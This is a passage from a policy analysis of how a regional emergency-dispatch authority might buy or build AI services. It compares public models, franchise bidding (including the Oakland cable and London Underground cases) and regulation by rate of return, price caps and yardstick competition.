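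The evidence is too mixed for an authority to assume that its own staff would be more expensive or safer. It has to estimate cost and safety for the particular arrangement it is considering.

### A model trained by government

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a public model openly. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. Version 1.5 added images and audio. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) lists a core team of 23 and more than 90 other contributors.

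*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest version of Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours to train (a GPU-hour is one specialized chip running for an hour). Training Olmo 3.1, a smaller American model, cost about $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, Apertus's final training run would have cost about $12m. Experiments and failed attempts typically bring the total to between 1.2 and 4 times the cost of the final run, or $14m to $48m before salaries. Swisscom (2025) puts the computing investment in Apertus and related specialist models at more than 10 million GPU-hours.

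Apertus is useful for some tasks but well behind the best models. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than 4 million downloads and at least 70 known deployments. Artificialy, a Swiss AI company, often prefers it for translation, but Federico Magnolfi, a manager there, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it was released. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested it for answering citizens' questions but had not yet used it for a client, mainly because its answers too often went beyond the available sources. The same fault would be serious in a summary for an ambulance crew.

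For speech, Xu and colleagues report that version 1.5 does best on long recordings and less common languages, while specialized models transcribe English better. An emergency service might therefore use it to translate less common languages but not to transcribe most of its calls.

### A downloaded model run by government

An authority can avoid most of the training cost by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Developers of these models publish them in finished form for others to download. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which matters little for stable tasks such as transcription.

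Singapore moved towards this approach after training its own models. Its government-funded SEA-LION project built two small models from scratch in 2023, partly because the licence of the best available open model barred commercial use. Later versions adapted other developers' models to Southeast Asian languages. According to figures from Lu and colleagues, adapting one 70-billion-parameter model took about 76,000 GPU-hours, just over 1% of what Apertus needed for a model of the same size. At $2 per GPU-hour, the adaptation would cost about $152,000.

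*Buy versus Build an LLM* advises governments with limited money or expertise to adapt an existing model, even though several of its writers worked on Apertus or SEA-LION and had good reason to favour building from scratch.

The Swiss canton of Ticino is introducing its own translation system based on Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* says the system keeps the technology and sensitive documents under the canton's control. The main user is the migration office, which handles personal documents in many languages. The office's needs are close to those of an emergency centre, except that its staff have time to correct a bad translation.

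Staff are the main cost of running a downloaded model. Keeping two engineers on duty at all hours takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week, and about twelve once the authority allows for holidays and sickness. In the illustrative region, twelve engineers at $200,000 each and $0.6m for servers come to $3m a year. This would replace the $2m of model rent in a vendor's costs, raising the region's yearly cost from $10m to $11m. Public operation would therefore be cheaper if a vendor's price were more than 10% above its costs.

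In-house teams also fail. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot for legal questions, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, although Lu and colleagues call it internally developed, so the city was responsible for answers from a model it did not control. Britain's Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, has had better results with Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations. In a 2025 trial with more than 2,000 responses, the government said the tool found nearly the same themes as officials. The task suits AI because officials can check the results before anyone acts on them.

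### Government-owned facilities run by a contractor

A government can also own the machines and hire a company to run them. The US Department of Energy runs 16 of its 17 national laboratories this way, including those that design nuclear weapons. The contractor employs the scientists and can pay them more than the civil service can, and the government can change contractors without rebuilding the laboratory.

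The Pentagon's Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building military AI, opened in 2021. Sitaraman and Pascal point out in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that a private contractor developed and operated it and that it relied on a private cloud, so they don't count it as truly public.

Public ownership of the machines makes it easier to replace the operator, but does not stop hidden cost cutting during the operator's term. Hart and colleagues would agree, because a company that runs a government-owned prison for a fixed term makes the daily decisions and has the same reasons to cut corners as an owner.

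The table compares the illustrative region's yearly costs, assuming that a region training its own model would train a new one every three years and employ 25 researchers at $250,000 each, and that a contractor would charge an 8% fee.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Who employs the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor with a rented model, before profit | $10m | The vendor |
| Authority runs a downloaded model | $11m | The authority, about 12 |
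| Contractor runs the same model on the authority's machines | $12m | The contractor |
| Authority trains and runs its own model | $22m to $33m | The authority, about 37 |

Training a model for one region is wasteful, because ten regions sharing it would each pay only $1m to $2m of the extra cost of $11m to $22m. Only a national government, or several together, should consider training one.

### The argument over public AI

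Sitaraman and Pascal, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, want the US government to own data centres, build models and hire its own AI staff, while regulating private AI companies like utilities. Their main concern is dependence on private companies. They cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces relied on, as an example of how one person can obstruct government policy. They also argue that a government with its own engineers is better at judging what vendors offer, and can bring work in-house if vendors charge too much.

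The security researcher Bruce Schneier similarly argues in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, on Schneier on Security, that a public model would set a baseline of price and quality for companies to match. A small public operation could do this for dispatch. Running two of the region's twenty centres would cost about $2.4m a year in certification, integration and training. If a vendor was charging $16m for the rest of the region, the public operation would pay for itself by lowering that price by 15%. The authority would also learn what the work costs.

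The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that wants AI built as public infrastructure, asks for access for everyone, public control and permanent funding. It argues that regulation can slow companies down but can't steer them towards what the public needs. Its case is weaker on permanence, since a council can cancel a public system in a bad budget year just as a vendor can retire a product.

The economist Jeremy Nighohossian argues the opposite in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He expects a government model to be obsolete before it is finished, and points to the American tax agency's outdated software and to Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance site that failed at its launch in 2013. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the same site as an example of what goes wrong when governments rely on contractors. Both readings are fair, because contractors built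 the site and officials managed them badly. An authority without technical staff is likely to struggle whether it builds a system itself or buys one from a contractor.

Apertus supports Nighohossian's objection about slow upgrading, at least for governments that train their own models. The objection applies much less to governments that download existing models. SEA-LION, for example, has switched to newer base models as they came out.

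Nighohossian also objects to the cost, because a government would have to bid against the richest companies in history for chips and engineers. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that public AI would serve needs that companies neglect, and that the United States has paid for projects as large as the Apollo programme. Their reply may justify a national research effort, but it doesn't help a regional emergency service. The region has a better answer to the objection, because it doesn't need to train a model.

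The shortage of skilled staff is a more serious problem. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead engineer can delay an advanced model by months or even years. Sitaraman and Pascal expect people who believe in the mission to work for less, but they offer little evidence. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), notes that Apertus lets students work on a modern model, which few universities can offer. This adds to the supply of engineers, although companies can then hire them away. A team of twelve to run a downloaded model is easier to recruit than the staff of a research laboratory, but if three of them leave at once, the region can no longer keep two on duty around the clock.

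Nighohossian also worries about political control. Politicians might place data centres in their allies' districts, or have a model treat one newspaper as more reliable than another. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge the US government's record of spying on civil rights leaders, and want strict privacy rules and independent oversight. The choice of newspapers hardly matters for dispatch software, but jobs and contracts do. Hart and colleagues show that political self-interest can distort the decision to privatize in either direction. A politician who takes bribes will prefer to privatize, because a company will pay for a profitable contract, but nobody will pay much for a public job that another official can take away. If politicians want the votes of public employees, they will prefer to keep too many of them.

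### What a public operator still buys

A publicly run service still needs suppliers. Apertus ran on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia chips. Engineers from Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise helped write *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the team overcame storage bottlenecks and unstable connections between the machines.

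| Form of public provision | What the authority still buys | What a supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Government trains the model | Chips, electricity, network lines | Raise prices or delay new machines |
| Government runs a downloaded model | These, and future models | Stop publishing models or tighten the licence |
| Contractor runs the government's machines | These, and the operating staff | Withdraw staff or cut corners |

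Most of these threats take effect slowly. A developer can cut off a rented model within a day, but it can't take back one that the authority has downloaded under a permanent licence. If the developer stops publishing new versions, the authority can keep using the old one while it looks for a replacement. Chips the authority already has also keep working when the manufacturer raises its prices, so an authority with spare parts has time to find another supplier.

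An authority that moves the model into its own data centre relies even more on electricity and network lines, which can still fail without warning. It needs a second site with separate power and cables, or it will only replace the vendor's outages with its own. American air traffic control is already a public service that employs its own controllers, but the ground stop of November 2026 began in the network it buys from L3Harris.

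## Awarding an exclusive franchise

An authority that chooses a single private vendor gives up competition for individual calls, but it can still make vendors compete for the contract. A World Bank note on franchising traces the idea to the Victorian reformer Edwin Chadwick, who distinguished competition "within the field" from "competition for the field". In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the American economist Harold Demsetz used it to argue that a monopoly supplier need not charge a monopoly price, because many firms can bid to become the sole supplier. If the contract goes to whoever offers users the lowest price, a firm that bids far above its cost will lose to one that doesn't.

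Demsetz's example was a state that makes drivers buy new licence plates every year. One factory can make all the plates more cheaply than several could, but without competition it would charge a monopoly price. If several factories bid for each year's contract, the winning price should be close to the cost of making a plate.

Competition for the franchise keeps prices down only if firms bid on the price they will charge users. If a regional government sold the franchise to the highest payer without limiting that price, a vendor with costs of $10m a year might pay $6m a year to win, then charge the local emergency centres $16m a year.

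Demsetz's argument assumes that several able firms bid without colluding, that the contract can specify the service, and that rivals have a fair chance when the contract is rebid. Licence plates meet these conditions. Anyone can inspect a plate, and a factory that loses the contract can stamp other products.

### Williamson's reply

Demsetz set aside durable equipment and uncertainty as "irrelevant complications". Williamson replied in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) that they are the main problem for most utilities, and he developed the argument in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

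Price is a poor basis for choosing between bidders that offer different things. One may promise durable equipment, another a backup system and a third more maintenance staff, and the authority may be unable to tell which will keep the service running. Over a long contract, costs and technology change in ways the contract doesn't cover, so the two sides have to renegotiate. A firm that is good at dealing with officials may then do better than one that is good at providing the service.

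Short contracts require less foresight, but they bring the next auction sooner, and the incumbent's equipment and experienced staff give it an advantage. The legal scholar Richard Posner proposed letting a new winner buy the incumbent's equipment at its original cost less depreciation. Williamson expected disputes over both figures, since a firm that buys equipment from its own affiliate can inflate the original cost. An authority can hire auditors and arbitrators to settle such disputes, but it is then effectively regulating the firm.

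Williamson still thought franchising could work for local airline routes and perhaps postal service, because the government can own the terminals and a firm that loses the franchise can sell its planes or trucks. In emergency dispatch, rented servers are as easy to reuse as trucks, but local work such as corrected street data is hard to reuse elsewhere, which is another reason for the authority to own that work.

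### The Oakland cable franchise

Oakland, California, tried something close to Demsetz's scheme. In April 1970, after ten months of talks with companies and community groups, the city invited five applicants to bid for a 15-year cable television franchise. The franchise would go to the applicant that offered the lowest price for System A, a basic service with 12 television channels. The city left System B, which would carry extra programmes, largely undefined and planned to agree its price later.

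Focus Cable bid $1.70 a month, Cablecom-General $3.48 and TelePrompTer $5.95. When it bid, Focus told the city that it had lost the experienced partner it needed to qualify. Officials were reluctant to reject Focus because it was far cheaper than the others, was the only local bidder and represented an ethnic minority. Two weeks later TelePrompTer offered to finance Focus, and in return TelePrompTer got an option to own 80% of the company for $8,000.

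The city awarded Focus the franchise in November 1970. The following March, Focus asked to charge $4.45 for System B, and the city agreed the next day. Focus had won the competition on its $1.70 monthly charge, but by late 1974, 93% of the 11,131 subscribers took both systems and paid $6.15 a month.

Focus was supposed to finish the network by December 1973, but by the following spring it had completed only 55%. Fewer households had subscribed than it had expected. It had first estimated the cost at $11.8m and now expected $21.4m, while city staff estimated $18.7m. The staff blamed inflation, possible mismanagement and an underestimate of the work. Focus asked for two more years, permission to serve only 90% of households, a simpler network and a waiver of damages for the delay.

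The staff considered holding Focus to the contract, but expected complaints, possible lawsuits and a long struggle with a "recalcitrant operator". They thought other companies would offer only the minimum that federal rules required, and they rejected public ownership for philosophical and financial reasons. So they recommended a compromise, and the council approved one in 1974. Focus got more time and could leave the network's second cable switched off. It could also charge $1.70 instead of 34 cents for each additional System A outlet in a home. It paid $36,000 in damages. The original terms would have cost it at least twenty times as much and might have bankrupted it.

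Oakland could legally end the franchise after thirty days' notice and a hearing, and it could buy the network. Williamson gives several reasons why it did neither. The two sides had no clear and cheap way to value a half-built network, so a takeover would have meant lawsuits and delay. The city's staff didn't know how to run a cable system, and a change of operator could have interrupted service. The officials who had chosen Focus would also have had to admit a mistake. An authority in charge of emergency calls would face the same pressures, and an interruption would be far more dangerous.

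Williamson suspected Focus of "buying in", or bidding low to win and planning to raise the price later, but could not prove it. He also acknowledged that Oakland had more trouble than most cities.

### How other franchises turned out

Broader studies of cable television are more favourable to Demsetz. Zupan (1989), in *The Efficacy of Franchise Bidding Schemes in the Case of Cable Television*, concluded that companies seldom broke their promises, and that when they did, it seemed to be because the market had changed unexpectedly. Robin Prager's 1990 study, *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets*, surveyed local officials across the continental United States and found some opportunism by winning companies, but nothing severe. The officials may have been too kind, since some were presumably judging franchises that they or their colleagues had awarded.

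Cities removed the incumbent in only seven of 3,516 decisions on renewing cable franchises in the 1980s, according to a count by Zupan cited in *Contestable Licensing* (Neeman and Orosel, 2004). This alone doesn't show that renewal failed, because a city has no reason to replace a good company. But a 1984 federal law also made it harder to refuse a renewal, and a threat that cities carry out about once in 500 cases is unlikely to worry a bad company much.

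The record for infrastructure is worse. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch 2004) studied about 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean for the World Bank. In updated figures, 68% of contracts were renegotiated overall, with 41% in electricity, 78% in transport and 92% in water. Renegotiation came about three years after signing on average, roughly the point at which Focus asked Oakland for relief. Contracts are renegotiated in rich countries too, including about 40% of American highway contracts.

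Renegotiation can be a reasonable response to new needs, so these rates overstate how often companies exploited governments. Design and preparation evidently matter, since Colombia's road concessions had seven times as many renegotiations as Chile's or Peru's between 1993 and 2010.

*Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* (Littlechild, 2001) compares Oakland's franchise with the 30-year contract that London Underground awarded in 1998 to run and renew its electricity network. London Underground avoided most of Oakland's problems. The winner, Seeboard Powerlink, had bid for a well-specified service, and the Underground kept 30 of its own specialists to monitor it. By 2001 the two sides had not renegotiated the terms. The comparison is good evidence about how to award a franchise, but it covers only the first three years of the London contract, so it doesn't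 show how such a franchise ends.

### What to make exclusive, and over what area

Oakland's main mistake was to exclude from the competition a service that nearly everyone would buy. Suppose one dispatch vendor bids $4 a call for transcription and later charges another $4 for triage, while its rival would have charged $5 and $1. The first vendor wins on transcription, but once every centre uses both functions, the region pays $16m a year for two million calls instead of $12m. Bidders should therefore price everything that most centres are likely to use. The authority should keep the right to buy from another firm any service it can't yet describe.

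Exclusivity can prevent a vendor from blaming faults on someone else's work. London Underground let only Seeboard Powerlink work on the network for this reason. But the Underground could give new work to another company if Seeboard Powerlink failed to show that it had kept the cost of that work to a reasonable minimum. A dispatch franchise could give one vendor sole responsibility for the software that handles live calls, without giving it exclusive rights to the base model, the phone lines or the call recordings.

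Serving a larger area doesn't necessarily lower costs. By one estimate for cable television, average cost fell from $14 to $8 when the share of homes that subscribed rose from 40% to 80%, but by only 0.2% when the network covered 10% more homes. It was therefore wasteful for two companies to serve the same streets, but having separate companies in neighbouring towns added little cost. The illustrative region could likewise award two franchises of ten centres each, for about $2m a year more than a single franchise would cost.

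Awarding franchises one after another could attract more bidders. Israel auctioned its cable areas in sequence, and *Sequential Auctions of Israeli Cable Television Licenses* (Gandal, 1995) found greater competition in later rounds, mainly because the value of a licence depended on who held the neighbouring ones. The drawback is that the winner of the first franchise may also value the second more than other bidders do, and end up with both.

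### How many bidders are enough

Suppose each bidder's yearly cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $9m and $12m, and the authority won't pay more than $12m. In a competitive auction, the winner can charge roughly what the second-cheapest firm would need. With *n* bidders, the expected price in millions is

9 + 6 / (*n* + 1)

A sole bidder can charge the full $12m a year. With two bidders, the expected price falls to $11m, with three to $10.5m and with four to $10.2m. The second bidder saves $1m a year and the fourth only $0.3m, so the authority should work hardest to attract a second. Three is a sensible target, because one may drop out. London Underground approved four groups of companies and took two to the final round, where their bids were within a few percent of each other.

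A credible public alternative can take the place of a second bidder. The authority could run a downloaded model itself for about $11m a year, as estimated earlier. If it is prepared to do so, a lone bidder can't charge more than that, which is also the expected price with two bidders. The British Treasury made a similar check by comparing the final offer for the Underground contract with the estimated cost of the Underground doing the work itself.

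### Hidden tests and parallel pilots

The authority can test the products to answer Williamson's doubt about comparing technical promises. It should use recorded calls that no bidder has seen, since a vendor could tune its software to examples it receives in advance. It should run the tests on its own machines to keep the recordings secret for the next award. It should also require the winner to launch with the version the authority tested.

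On 200,000 difficult calls, a product that gets 1% wrong makes about 2,000 errors. A gap of 130 errors between two products would then be unlikely to be due to chance, so the test can detect fairly small differences.

A pilot can't do this. If two finalists each handle the calls at two centres for three months, each will take about 50,000 calls and, at a rate of one error in a thousand, make about 50 errors. Chance could easily produce a gap of 15, so a much worse product might look just as good. Pilots are useful for finding out whether call takers understand the screens, whether the software works with the dispatch system, and what happens when it stops. At the rates used earlier, these two pilots would cost about $1.4m, which is small next to a contract worth $100m over ten years.

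### Scoring price against safety

London Underground required bidders to pass its engineering, safety and staffing standards, then chose mainly on price. This prevents an unsafe firm from winning with a low bid. But a vendor that far exceeds the safety standard gets no credit for it.

The authority can add a charge for expected errors to each acceptable bid. If *P* is the yearly price, *E* the number of dangerous errors expected each year and *h* the harm from each, the lowest value of

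*P* + *hE*

wins. With one death per 200 wrong addresses and $10m a death, as in the earlier example, each error costs $50,000. A vendor that charges $10m and makes 100 of them a year scores $15m, while one that charges $11m and makes 60 scores $14m and should win. The usual scheme, with perhaps 70 points for price and 30 for quality, also puts a value on errors, but hides it in the way the buyer scales the points.

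The error count has to come from the authority's tests. Neeman and Orosel warn that competition over terms can select firms that promise excellent service but deliver very poor service. They propose instead auctioning the licence for a lump sum and letting rivals make new offers at any time, while the regulator controls the price separately. If a rival matches the incumbent's offer, the regulator keeps the incumbent only if its service has been good. A good firm can expect to keep the licence for years, so it can afford to pay more than a firm that plans to cut quality and will soon lose the licence. Their model assumes a large supply of equally capable firms, which a region with three bidders doesn't have.

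### How long the franchise should last

A longer term spreads the vendor's set-up costs over more years. The $18m in the earlier example comes to $6m a year over three years and $1.8m a year over ten. Extending the term to fifteen years would save only another $0.6m a year, so spreading these costs is a weak reason for a very long term, such as the 25 years of AT&T's FirstNet contract.

London Underground chose a thirty-year term partly to avoid repeatedly moving staff between employers. Its consultants had also told it to expect no dramatic technical advances. That expectation would be wrong for AI models, though it may be right for phone lines and street maps. If the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps halving every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, it will halve 18 times in twelve years.

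The table compares four ways to cover twelve years. It assumes that $3m of the $18m goes on testing and adapting the AI model, and that this work must be repeated for each new model. Model rent starts at $2m a year and halves every three years, a cautious assumption because the authority may want better models as well as cheaper ones. The other costs of handling calls stay at $2m a year.

| Arrangement over twelve years | Set-up | Handling calls | Coordination | Total |
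|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contract, with the same model and price throughout | $18m | $48m | – | $66m |
| Four three-year contracts, each with a new vendor | $72m | $35m | – | $107m |
| One contract that reopens every three years | $27m | $35m to $48m | – | $62m to $75m |
| One contract for the application and its connections, with a separate model contract every three years | $27m | $35m | $6m | $68m |

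The single fixed contract looks cheap, but by its end the region would be using a twelve-year-old model. Short contracts are by far the most expensive. Keeping the same vendor might not save much, because a challenger would have to recover $18m, so the incumbent could bid only slightly less than the challenger and still win.

A contract with reopening dates lets the government and the vendor change the model, the standards and the related prices every three years while the rest of the contract stays in force. It costs $62m if the vendor passes on the whole fall in model rent and $75m if the vendor keeps all of the savings. London Underground protected itself in a similar position by requiring bidders to hand over the financial model behind their price. When London Underground wanted a change, the two sides put the new costs into that financial model and set a price that left the winning bidder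 no better or worse off. For one large change, a member of the winning group had to show that its price was in line with its last 20 jobs.

Separating the model contract makes AI developers compete every three years, but it adds the work of tracing errors between vendors, estimated in the table at $0.5m a year. On these figures, separation is cheaper than reopening if a sole vendor would keep more than about half of the fall in model rent. London Underground similarly took electricity purchasing out of its contract because the market was opening to competition and it expected the price to fall.

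For most authorities, the best choice seems to be a term of about ten years for the application and separate contracts of about three years for the model, because this arrangement relies less on the authority's skill in bargaining with a sole vendor. An authority without staff who can test models and trace faults would do better with one vendor and regular dates for reopening the contract.

Any long contract also needs break points, dates on which the authority can leave without proving a breach. The contract should set the payment for leaving on each date, so that the two sides don't have to value the work during a dispute, as Oakland would have had to. If the vendor recovers its $18m evenly over twelve years, leaving after six would cost the authority $9m.

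The authority should be able to end the contract without making that payment if the service is bad. London Underground gives Seeboard Powerlink points for failures in 36 categories, from equipment faults to late reports. Too many points lead to a warning, and after three warnings the Underground can end the contract. Littlechild reports that the company's lenders take the points particularly seriously, which gives the company another reason to avoid getting them.

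### Signs of a failing award

If only one firm bids, the authority should ask other firms why they stayed away. The contract may demand experience that only the incumbent has, or give bidders too little time to connect to the dispatch system. Relaxing such a condition and starting again takes some months, but in the example above, a ten-year award to a lone bidder could cost $10m more than one with two bidders.

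If one bid is far below the others, the government should find out why before it awards the franchise. If handling the calls costs $4m a year and set-up costs $6m, a vendor that offers to do both for $6m probably expects to recover the rest through later changes. It might also have a cheaper method, or accept a loss to win its first large customer. The bidder's financial model should show which of these is true, and whether the bidder has left something out. A guarantee from the parent company, which London Underground required, makes it harder for the vendor to threaten bankruptcy later.

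Early requests to change the contract are more worrying when they come from the vendor. London Underground and Seeboard Powerlink had discussed nearly 200 changes worth about £100m by 2001, but these mostly reflected the Underground's own new requirements, and the contract already set out how to price them. Focus, by contrast, asked to be released from its own commitments. World Bank guidance recommends an independent review outside the purchasing agency whenever a renegotiation adds significant investment.

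The losing bids set a simple limit on later price increases. If the winner bid $10m a year and the runner-up $10.4m, a change that adds $0.5m a year for the same service makes the winner more expensive than the firm it beat. The authority should then refuse the change or reopen the competition. Either is easier in the first year, when the runner-up may still have its team and call takers don't yet depend on the winner's software.

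## Setting the price and the service standard of a sole vendor

The losing bids limit price increases only while they are recent. Five years into a franchise, nobody knows what the runner-up would charge, so the authority needs another way to decide what its only vendor may charge.

### Costs plus a return

American utility commissions have traditionally used rate-of-return regulation, which lets a company recover its costs and earn a set percentage on what it has invested. The company's yearly revenue is

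R = O + D + sB

where O is operating cost, D is depreciation, B is the value of its assets after depreciation, and s is the return the regulator allows. Suppose a dispatch vendor spends $18m on set-up, writes it off over three years, and spends $4m a year handling calls. If s is 10%, it may charge $4m + $6m + $1.8m, or $11.8m, in the first year.

A company that expects to recover its investment can borrow cheaply, which helps when it builds things that last for decades. But it earns a profit only on B. *Regulation and Utility Performance* points out that an electricity company makes no profit on trimming trees, even though branches falling on its lines cause power cuts. A dispatch vendor would likewise make no profit on testing difficult calls or monitoring the system at night.

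In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that such a company will invest too much if s is higher than k, its own cost of capital. An unregulated company stops buying equipment when another dollar of it would bring in only k a year. A regulated one continues until the figure falls to

k − λ(s − k) / (1 − λ)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the profit the company would gain if the regulator let it collect one more dollar. Because s exceeds k, this is less than the equipment costs.

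Suppose the dispatch vendor can rent servers for $1m a year, or buy them for $4m and use them for four years. Renting costs $4m over the four years. If the vendor buys, the authority pays $4m in depreciation plus 10% a year on a balance that falls from $4m to $1m, which adds another $1m. If the vendor's cost of capital is 7%, it needs only $0.7m of that $1m to pay its investors, so it makes an extra $0.3m by choosing the more expensive option.

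The cost of this effect to electricity customers is uncertain. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) reports that household rates at investor-owned American utilities rose 93% between 2000 and 2024, and that publicly owned utilities charged less in each of those years. It adds that people still disagree about whether overinvestment explains the gap. Brown and Sappington (2023), in *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector*, describe how the British regulator, Ofgem, tries to prevent overinvestment. Ofgem bases a company's revenue on the total that an efficient company should spend, however the company divides the money between equipment and running costs.

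Rate-of-return regulation also gives a company little reason to save money, because the regulator passes any saving on to customers at the next review. But reviews can be rare, and a company keeps its savings until the next one. The economist Joskow found that about a third of American electricity companies had no formal review between 1958 and 1972. Some states have since let companies adjust their rates every year to match their actual costs, which removes this accidental incentive to save. An authority that paid a vendor's invoices plus a percentage would also give the vendor little reason to save.

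### Inflation minus X

A price cap gives the vendor a reason to save by fixing its price for some years, whatever its costs turn out to be. Each year the price changes by a formula set in advance:

P(t) = P(t − 1) × (1 + I − X)

The regulator can adjust the price each year by inflation minus X, where X is the efficiency gain it expects that year. With inflation of 3% and an X of 5%, a price of $5 a call falls to $4.90, and the vendor keeps anything it saves beyond that. William Baumol proposed such a rule for AT&T in 1982, and Stephen Littlechild did the same for British Telecom a year later.

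Price caps seem to reduce costs. Brown and Sappington cite a study of German electricity networks, which cut their costs more when they had stronger financial incentives to do so. They also cite a study that found that productivity grew faster in Britain, under price caps, than in Japan, under cost-based regulation. The German evidence is more convincing, because Britain privatized its networks during the same period.

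An X of a few per cent is far too small for AI because its costs fall so fast. If a vendor's cost halves every year, a price fixed at the starting cost is 32 times the vendor's cost after five years. A much larger X is risky too. If the authority expects costs to fall by 30% a year and they halve instead, the price after five years is more than five times cost. If it expects them to halve and they fall by only 30%, the price after five years is less than a fifth of cost, and the vendor will probably go bankrupt before then.

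Most of a dispatch vendor's costs fall more slowly than this. In the illustrative region, model rent is $2m of the vendor's $10m yearly cost. If the rent halves every year and nothing else changes, the yearly cost falls to about $8.1m after five years, so a fixed price of $10m would then be 24% above cost.

The table compares four ways to price the model rent over the first five years, when the rent costs the vendor $3.88m in total. The last column uses the earlier example of a $1.5m improvement that saves 20 cents a call, and shows how much of that saving the vendor would keep if it made the improvement at the start.

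| How the authority sets the price | Authority pays for the model | Vendor keeps from falling rent | Vendor keeps from the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for five years | $10.00m | $6.12m | $2.0m |
| Reset to actual cost every two years | $5.13m | $1.25m | $0.8m |
| Tied to an index of model prices | $3.88m | Nothing | $2.0m |
| Half of all savings go to the authority | $6.94m | $3.06m | $1.0m |

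The vendor would make the improvement only under a fixed price or an index. Frequent resets keep the price near cost but take away the vendor's savings before it recovers the $1.5m it would spend. Sharing the savings costs the authority more than frequent resets and still doesn't let the vendor recover that spending. An index works best here because the vendor can't change it by changing its own costs.

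The index shouldn't follow the price of one named model, since the developer could leave that price alone for years and then retire the model. It would be better to use the lowest price at which at least two developers offer a model that passes the authority's own tests. An ordinary cap can cover the other $8m. In millions of dollars, the region would then pay

8(1 + I − X)^t + 2M(t) / M(0)

after t years, where M is the index. With inflation of 3%, an X of 4% and an index that halves every year, the bill falls from $10m to about $8m in three years. An authority that buys the model under separate three-year contracts doesn't need the index, because AI developers compete on the rent each time.

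### Resets, reopeners and a choice of plans

Even under a good formula, prices eventually diverge from costs. Joskow reports that American regulators never use a simple cap alone for electricity distribution and typically reset prices to cost every three to five years. In Massachusetts's 2022 order for the company that serves Boston, about 450 of the 550 pages apply traditional cost rules to set the starting revenue and rates. A competitive award spares the authority most of this work at first, because the winning bid sets the starting price. At the first reset there is no new bid, so the authority will need accountants who can check the vendor's costs.

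A vendor that expects a price reset next year has little reason to save money this year. Alberta deals with this by letting electricity companies keep part of any extra return for two years after a plan ends.

The contract also has to define which unexpected events justify reopening the price. Alberta's rules allow it only for an event that management could not control or foresee and that has a large effect on the company. A new security law would qualify, but a developer's decision to retire its model should not, because the dispatch vendor chose that developer and could have tested a second model in advance.

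If the authority doesn't know how low the vendor's costs could go, it can offer a choice of plans. Suppose an efficient vendor could run the service for $8m and an inefficient one for $10m, and the authority thinks the two equally likely. A single cap has to be $10m, or the inefficient vendor would lose money. If the authority instead offers a choice between a $9m cap and repayment of actual costs, the efficient vendor takes the cap and earns $1m, while the inefficient one takes repayment. The authority's expected bill falls to $9.5m. Brown and Sappington note that regulators seldom offer such choices, partly because they are hard to design and partly because regulators fear looking weak.

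All these schemes depend on the authority keeping its promises. Once a vendor has spent $18m on set-up, it would accept any price above its $4m running cost rather than leave, so a council short of money may be tempted to cut the price. Vendors that expect this will invest less or bid higher.

### Yardstick competition

A regulator that oversees several similar vendors can use their costs to set each other's prices. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed that the price a regional monopoly receives should depend on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. In a simple version with n regions, the vendor in region i receives the average cost of all the others:

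p(i) = (total cost of all regions − c(i)) / (n − 1)

Suppose three regions have yearly costs of $10m, $12m and $14m.

| Region | Cost | Payment | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10m | $13m | $3m profit |
| B | $12m | $12m | None |
| C | $14m | $11m | $3m loss |

No vendor can raise its own payment by spending more. If the vendor in region C cuts its cost to $12m, it still receives $11m, so its loss shrinks to $1m. The payments for A and B fall by $1m each, and the total bill drops from $36m to $34m, which equals the three vendors' combined spending.

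The main economic argument for regional franchises is that they allow yardstick regulation, which is especially useful for AI because nobody has to predict X. When computing gets cheaper for every vendor, the payments fall automatically. Separate vendors in separate regions also duplicate less work than two vendors in one region would, since each region needs its own certification and integration anyway. Brown and Sappington cite two studies in which Scandinavian electricity companies tended to raise productivity particularly fast under yardstick regulation.

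The comparison gives a vendor no financial reason to cut costs if it holds every region. For each dollar it saves in A, the payments it receives for B and C fall by 50 cents each, so it gains nothing. Even a vendor with two of the three regions loses half of any saving. A national government that wants to use yardsticks should therefore limit how many regions one vendor can hold, and keep the right to block mergers.

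Separate vendors may also agree to report high costs. Chong and Huet (2006) modelled two identical firms under repeated yardstick regulation and found that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards a firm that tells the truth. Such a reward doesn't help if all the vendors rent the same base model. If the developer raises the rent by $1m in every region, the payment to each vendor also rises by $1m, so the dispatch vendors have little reason to resist.

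Costs also differ between regions for reasons no vendor can control. If C costs $3m more because its callers speak many more languages, the authority should subtract that amount before comparing costs and add it back to the payment for C. The vendor in C then receives $14m and breaks even. That vendor will argue for a larger adjustment, and the authority has little data to settle the argument because there are only three regions.

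### Penalties for poor service

A vendor can also cut costs by providing worse service. Littlechild recognized this danger in 1983. He thought it would be too difficult to list everything that matters to telephone customers and suggested a general duty to maintain quality instead.

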